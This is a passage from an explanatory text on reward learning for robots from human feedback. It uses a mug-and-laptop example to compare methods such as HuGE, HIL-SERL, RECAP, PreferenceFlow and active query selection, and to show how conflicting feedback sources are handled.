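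The formula treats these as two separate choices, each almost impossible for someone with a penalty of 20. Together they cut the robot's belief in that penalty from 0.5 to about 3 in 10 quadrillion. If the owner later sees the whole desk, they must choose B over A 17 times to bring the belief back above 0.5, compared with nine times after a single mistake.

The robot learned nothing new about the laptop from the comparison, because the same camera caused both mistakes. Agreement between two sources is reassuring only if their errors would have different causes.

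### Comparisons that only steer exploration

A reward has two jobs. It defines which outcome people want, and it helps the robot find a way there. Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023), in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, separate these jobs in a system called HuGE, short for Human Guided Exploration. A goal defines success, and people's comparisons only influence where the robot explores:

1. The program picks a goal, such as the mug standing on the mark.
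2. People look at two states the robot has already reached and pick the one that seems closer to the goal. They can answer whenever they like, and the robot doesn't wait.
3. A network learns from these answers to estimate the distance *f* from any state to the goal.
4. The program picks an earlier state, with a probability proportional to exp(−α*f*). The robot returns there and then moves at random.
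5. The policy trains on the robot's own movements through hindsight relabelling. People's answers play no part in this step.

Suppose the arm can explore from two positions, and only one of them leads to the mark. People's mistaken answers put the useful position at a distance of 3 and the dead end at 1. With α = 1, the arm explores from the useful position 12 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent without the answers. It still learns to reach the mark, but more slowly. With α = 10, it picks the useful position about twice in a billion attempts, and learning practically stops. So mistaken answers slow learning without stopping it, as long as the program doesn't give them too much weight.

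Torne and colleagues collected 2,678 answers from 109 people in 13 countries for a simulated kitchen task. The resulting policy did better than policies guided by answers from a simple program or by 1,670 answers from four people. When the researchers added noise to simulated answers, the robot needed more practice but still learned the task. Starting from five demonstrations in each case, a physical robot learned to pick up and place objects in 20 hours with about 130 answers, and to draw in 6 hours with 150.

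The separation also limits the effect of good feedback. Raters who dislike seeing the mug over the laptop might steer the arm's exploration elsewhere for a while, but if the arm happens to reach the mark along path A, the goal does not penalize that route.

### Corrections as practice data

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, built HIL-SERL, which combines a success classifier with corrections from a person who watches the robot practise:

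1. Someone steers the robot to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. This takes around five minutes, and the classifier trains on the images.
2. The person records 20 to 30 demonstrations.
3. The robot practises on the real task. It earns a reward when the classifier detects success, and the person takes over with a hand controller when the robot gets stuck or into trouble.
4. The program keeps one store of demonstrations and one of practice. Corrections go into both, while the robot's own movements go only into the practice store. Each training step draws equally from the two, so people's movements count for more than their number suggests.

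The researchers trained policies for 12 tasks, including inserting a memory card, assembling a shelf and fitting a timing belt. Each policy succeeded in all 100 test trials. Most took 1 to 2.5 hours to train, and the timing belt policy took 6. Policies trained to imitate people succeeded about half the time on average and took 9.6 seconds per attempt, compared with 5.4 for HIL-SERL. On most tasks, the imitation policies had learned from about as many demonstrations and corrections as the HIL-SERL policies.

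Two of the assembly tasks show how much each ingredient contributed:

| Training | Memory card | Car dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Practice with the classifier's reward, no human movements | 0% | 0% |
| The same, after 200 demonstrations | 48% | 0% |
| Imitation of demonstrations and corrections, no reward | 29% | 41% |
| HIL-SERL | 100% | 100% |

The robot couldn't learn these tasks reliably without corrections, but the classifier, not the corrections, defines the objective. The discount factor makes quicker successes worth more, so the robot learns to work faster than the people who correct it.

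In the mug example, this would work against the owner. Suppose the owner pushes the arm onto path B in most attempts, and the program stores every detour. If the arm completes path A a few times, it can still learn that A is worth 0.656 and B only 0.531, so it goes over the laptop once the owner stops watching. Luo and colleagues also crop all camera images to the area that matters for the task. If an engineer cropped out the laptop, the classifier couldn't penalise path A and the policy couldn't detect the laptop.

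### Corrections as right answers

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, give corrections more authority. Their method, RECAP, improves a vision-language-action model made by the company Physical Intelligence:

1. The robot attempts a task, and a person labels each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, an expert takes over to correct a mistake.
2. A value network learns to predict the return from any moment. The reward is −1 for every step, 0 at a successful end and a large negative number at a failed one.
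3. The program calculates each movement's advantage, which is how much better things went than the network had predicted.
4. It adds a text label to each training example, positive if the advantage is above a threshold and negative otherwise. The model trains on all of them. In use, it always receives the positive label, so it produces the kind of movement that went with that label in training.

The advantage is the reward collected over the next few steps, plus the new predicted value, minus the old one. Suppose the network predicts that the mug will take 6 more seconds to arrive, a value of −6. If, after one second of movement, it predicts 4 more seconds, the advantage is −1 − 4 + 6 = 1. If the arm makes no progress in that second and the prediction stays at 6, the advantage is −1.

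Amin and colleagues give every human correction the positive label, whatever the value network predicts. They justify this by assuming that experts always correct well, though they also write that even experts can't maintain consistent quality.

RECAP's objective therefore comes from the success labels, the time taken and the corrections. These can conflict. If the labellers accept path A as a success, its quick progress gets the positive label. When the owner pushes the arm onto path B, that detour gets the positive label too. The model then learns that both are good, and how often it takes each depends partly on how many examples of each it has. The conflict goes away if the labellers count every pass over the laptop as a failure. They could do so because the labels can cover more than the final result. In the espresso task, for example, an attempt that spills the coffee counts as a failure.

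The baseline was the same model, trained on demonstrations of each task. RECAP more than doubled the number of successful attempts per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved failures. The robot made espresso for 13 hours without a break. For assembling boxes, the researchers ran two rounds of 600 independent attempts and 360 with corrections. Successful attempts per hour fell after the first round but were double the starting rate after the second.

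In one test, RECAP changed how a robot folded T-shirts by using a stricter success label, without any corrections. The robot had often left the collar in the wrong position, so the researchers counted a fold as a success only if the collar was centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97 per cent of the time.

### Choosing what to ask

People's time is limited, so a robot that can use several kinds of feedback has to choose its questions well. The first version of DemPref looked for questions whose answers it couldn't predict. Bıyık and colleagues proved that, by this standard, showing the person the same trajectory twice is at least as good as any other question, because both answers are equally likely, even though the robot learns nothing from either.

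The replacement subtracts the person's uncertainty about the answer from the robot's. A good question is one whose answer the robot can't predict but the person can give easily. For example, a car learning how fast to merge shouldn't ask whether someone prefers 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. In studies with 15 people on simulated tasks and 12 on a physical robot, people found the new questions significantly easier.

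Bıyık and colleagues also proved that a robot learns at least as much if it receives the demonstrations before it asks its questions. A demonstration is equally informative whenever it comes, but the robot can choose better questions once it has seen one. The proof is only about the order in which to use the feedback, so it is consistent with the finding by Ghosal and colleagues that comparisons can be the better choice with a very unreliable person.

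The robot should stop asking when even the best question would give too little information to justify the mug owner's effort in answering it. Suppose that threshold is 0.2 bits. After the demonstration of path B, asking whether B is better than A would give about 0.40 bits, so the robot asks. If the owner picks B, no further question about the penalty can give more than 0.11 bits, so the robot stops. But it would also stop if two mistakes from the same camera had made it this confident.

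Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, have the robot choose both where and how to ask. Their robot already knows its task and has to learn which side effects to avoid, such as breaking a vase. It groups similar situations together and asks most often about the groups where its predictions have been most wrong. It then gives each format *f*, such as approving an action, correcting it or ranking two actions, a score:

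score(f) = ψ(f) / (V(f) × C(f)) + √(log t / (n(f) + ε))

Here ψ is the probability that the person will answer in that format, and C is the effort of answering. V is how far the robot's predictions still differ from the answers after it has learned from them. The square root favours formats the robot has rarely tried. In it, *t* is the number of rounds so far, *n* is the number of answers in that format, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero.

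Suppose the owner answers yes-or-no questions 90 per cent of the time at an effort of 1, and V is 0.6. The first part of the score is 0.9 / (1 × 0.6) = 1.5. Suppose the owner also agrees to correct the arm half the time at an effort of 4, and V is 0.1. The first part of that score is 0.5 / (4 × 0.1) = 1.25. The robot asks the yes-or-no question, unless it has tried corrections much less often than questions. If the owner agreed to correct the arm 80 per cent of the time, the first part of the score for corrections would be 2, and the robot would ask for a correction instead.

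Anand and Saisubramanian tested the method only in simulation. They assume the robot knows the person's effort and willingness in advance, and that every answer is correct. Someone still has to choose how much weight to give side effects relative to the task.

Sometimes a person chooses which type of feedback to give, and Jeon and colleagues argued that this choice is also evidence of what they want. Suppose the arm is one second along path A, and the robot is 90 per cent sure that the owner wants the mug delivered around the laptop. The other possibility is that the owner no longer wants the mug on the mark. An owner who wants the delivery would usually push the arm onto path B, which is worth 3 after subtracting the effort of pushing. Switching the arm off is worth −1, so the chance that this owner would do it is 0.018. An owner who no longer wants the delivery would almost certainly switch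 the arm off. If the owner switches it off, the robot's belief that the owner wants the delivery falls from 0.9 to 0.14.

A robot that considers only two options for the owner, pressing the off switch or doing nothing, would miss this, because the owner would almost certainly press the switch in both cases. But if the owner is across the room with a remote control and can't reach the arm, the robot can't learn anything about the delivery from the owner's choice of the switch.

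### When sources disagree

Now suppose the owner demonstrates path B at the desk but picks path A in clips from the cropped camera. If the robot multiplies the evidence, its belief that the penalty is 20 falls to about 1 in 7 million, and the arm goes over the laptop. If the formula allows for a random answer one time in ten, the belief is 0.33 and the arm goes around. The outcome depends on how reliable the engineers assumed each source to be, not on whether the owner could see the laptop.

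Engineers can instead decide in advance which source takes priority when they disagree. In HIL-SERL, the success classifier takes priority, and the method's lead over imitation supports this choice when the classifier measures everything people want. In RECAP, the person takes priority for the movements they correct. *ReF-HIL* (2026) uses corrections to shape the robot's estimates of how good its actions are, and describes experiments on five tasks with a physical arm.

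*PreferenceFlow* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses human corrections without any reward. The researchers trained a vision-language-action model on 50 demonstrations for each of four tasks, such as plugging in a network cable, and then froze it. They recorded 50 more attempts per task in which a person took over for a few seconds. For every ten steps of human movement, they generated the movement the frozen model would have made from the same starting point, and a second model learned to score the person's movement higher.

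When the robot works alone, the second model nudges its movements towards higher scores. Training keeps these nudges weak near movements from the demonstrations, so they mainly matter where someone had to step in. With this guidance, a physical arm succeeded in 90.5 per cent of 200 trials, up from 69 per cent for the frozen model alone. Training a model to imitate the human corrections gave 84.5 per cent, and the six-point difference could be due to chance. Guidance learned from success and failure labels gave 76 per cent. Tang and colleagues suggest that a label for a whole attempt gives little information about which movement to fix.

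In these experiments, the corrections and the success test had the same aim, to get a plug into its socket or a part into place, and no experiment deliberately made them conflict. The laptop case is harder because the owner's push expresses a preference that the success test doesn't measure. If the arm treats the push only as practice data, it can go back to path A, but if it treats every push as correct, it will also learn from accidental bumps.

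When its sources disagree, the robot can at least tell that one of them may be wrong, which it can't do when they all miss the same thing. The arm could take path B for now, since an unnecessary detour adds only two seconds, and ask the owner whether a mug may pass over the laptop. The answer would settle the question only if the owner is looking at the desk, not the video, when giving it.
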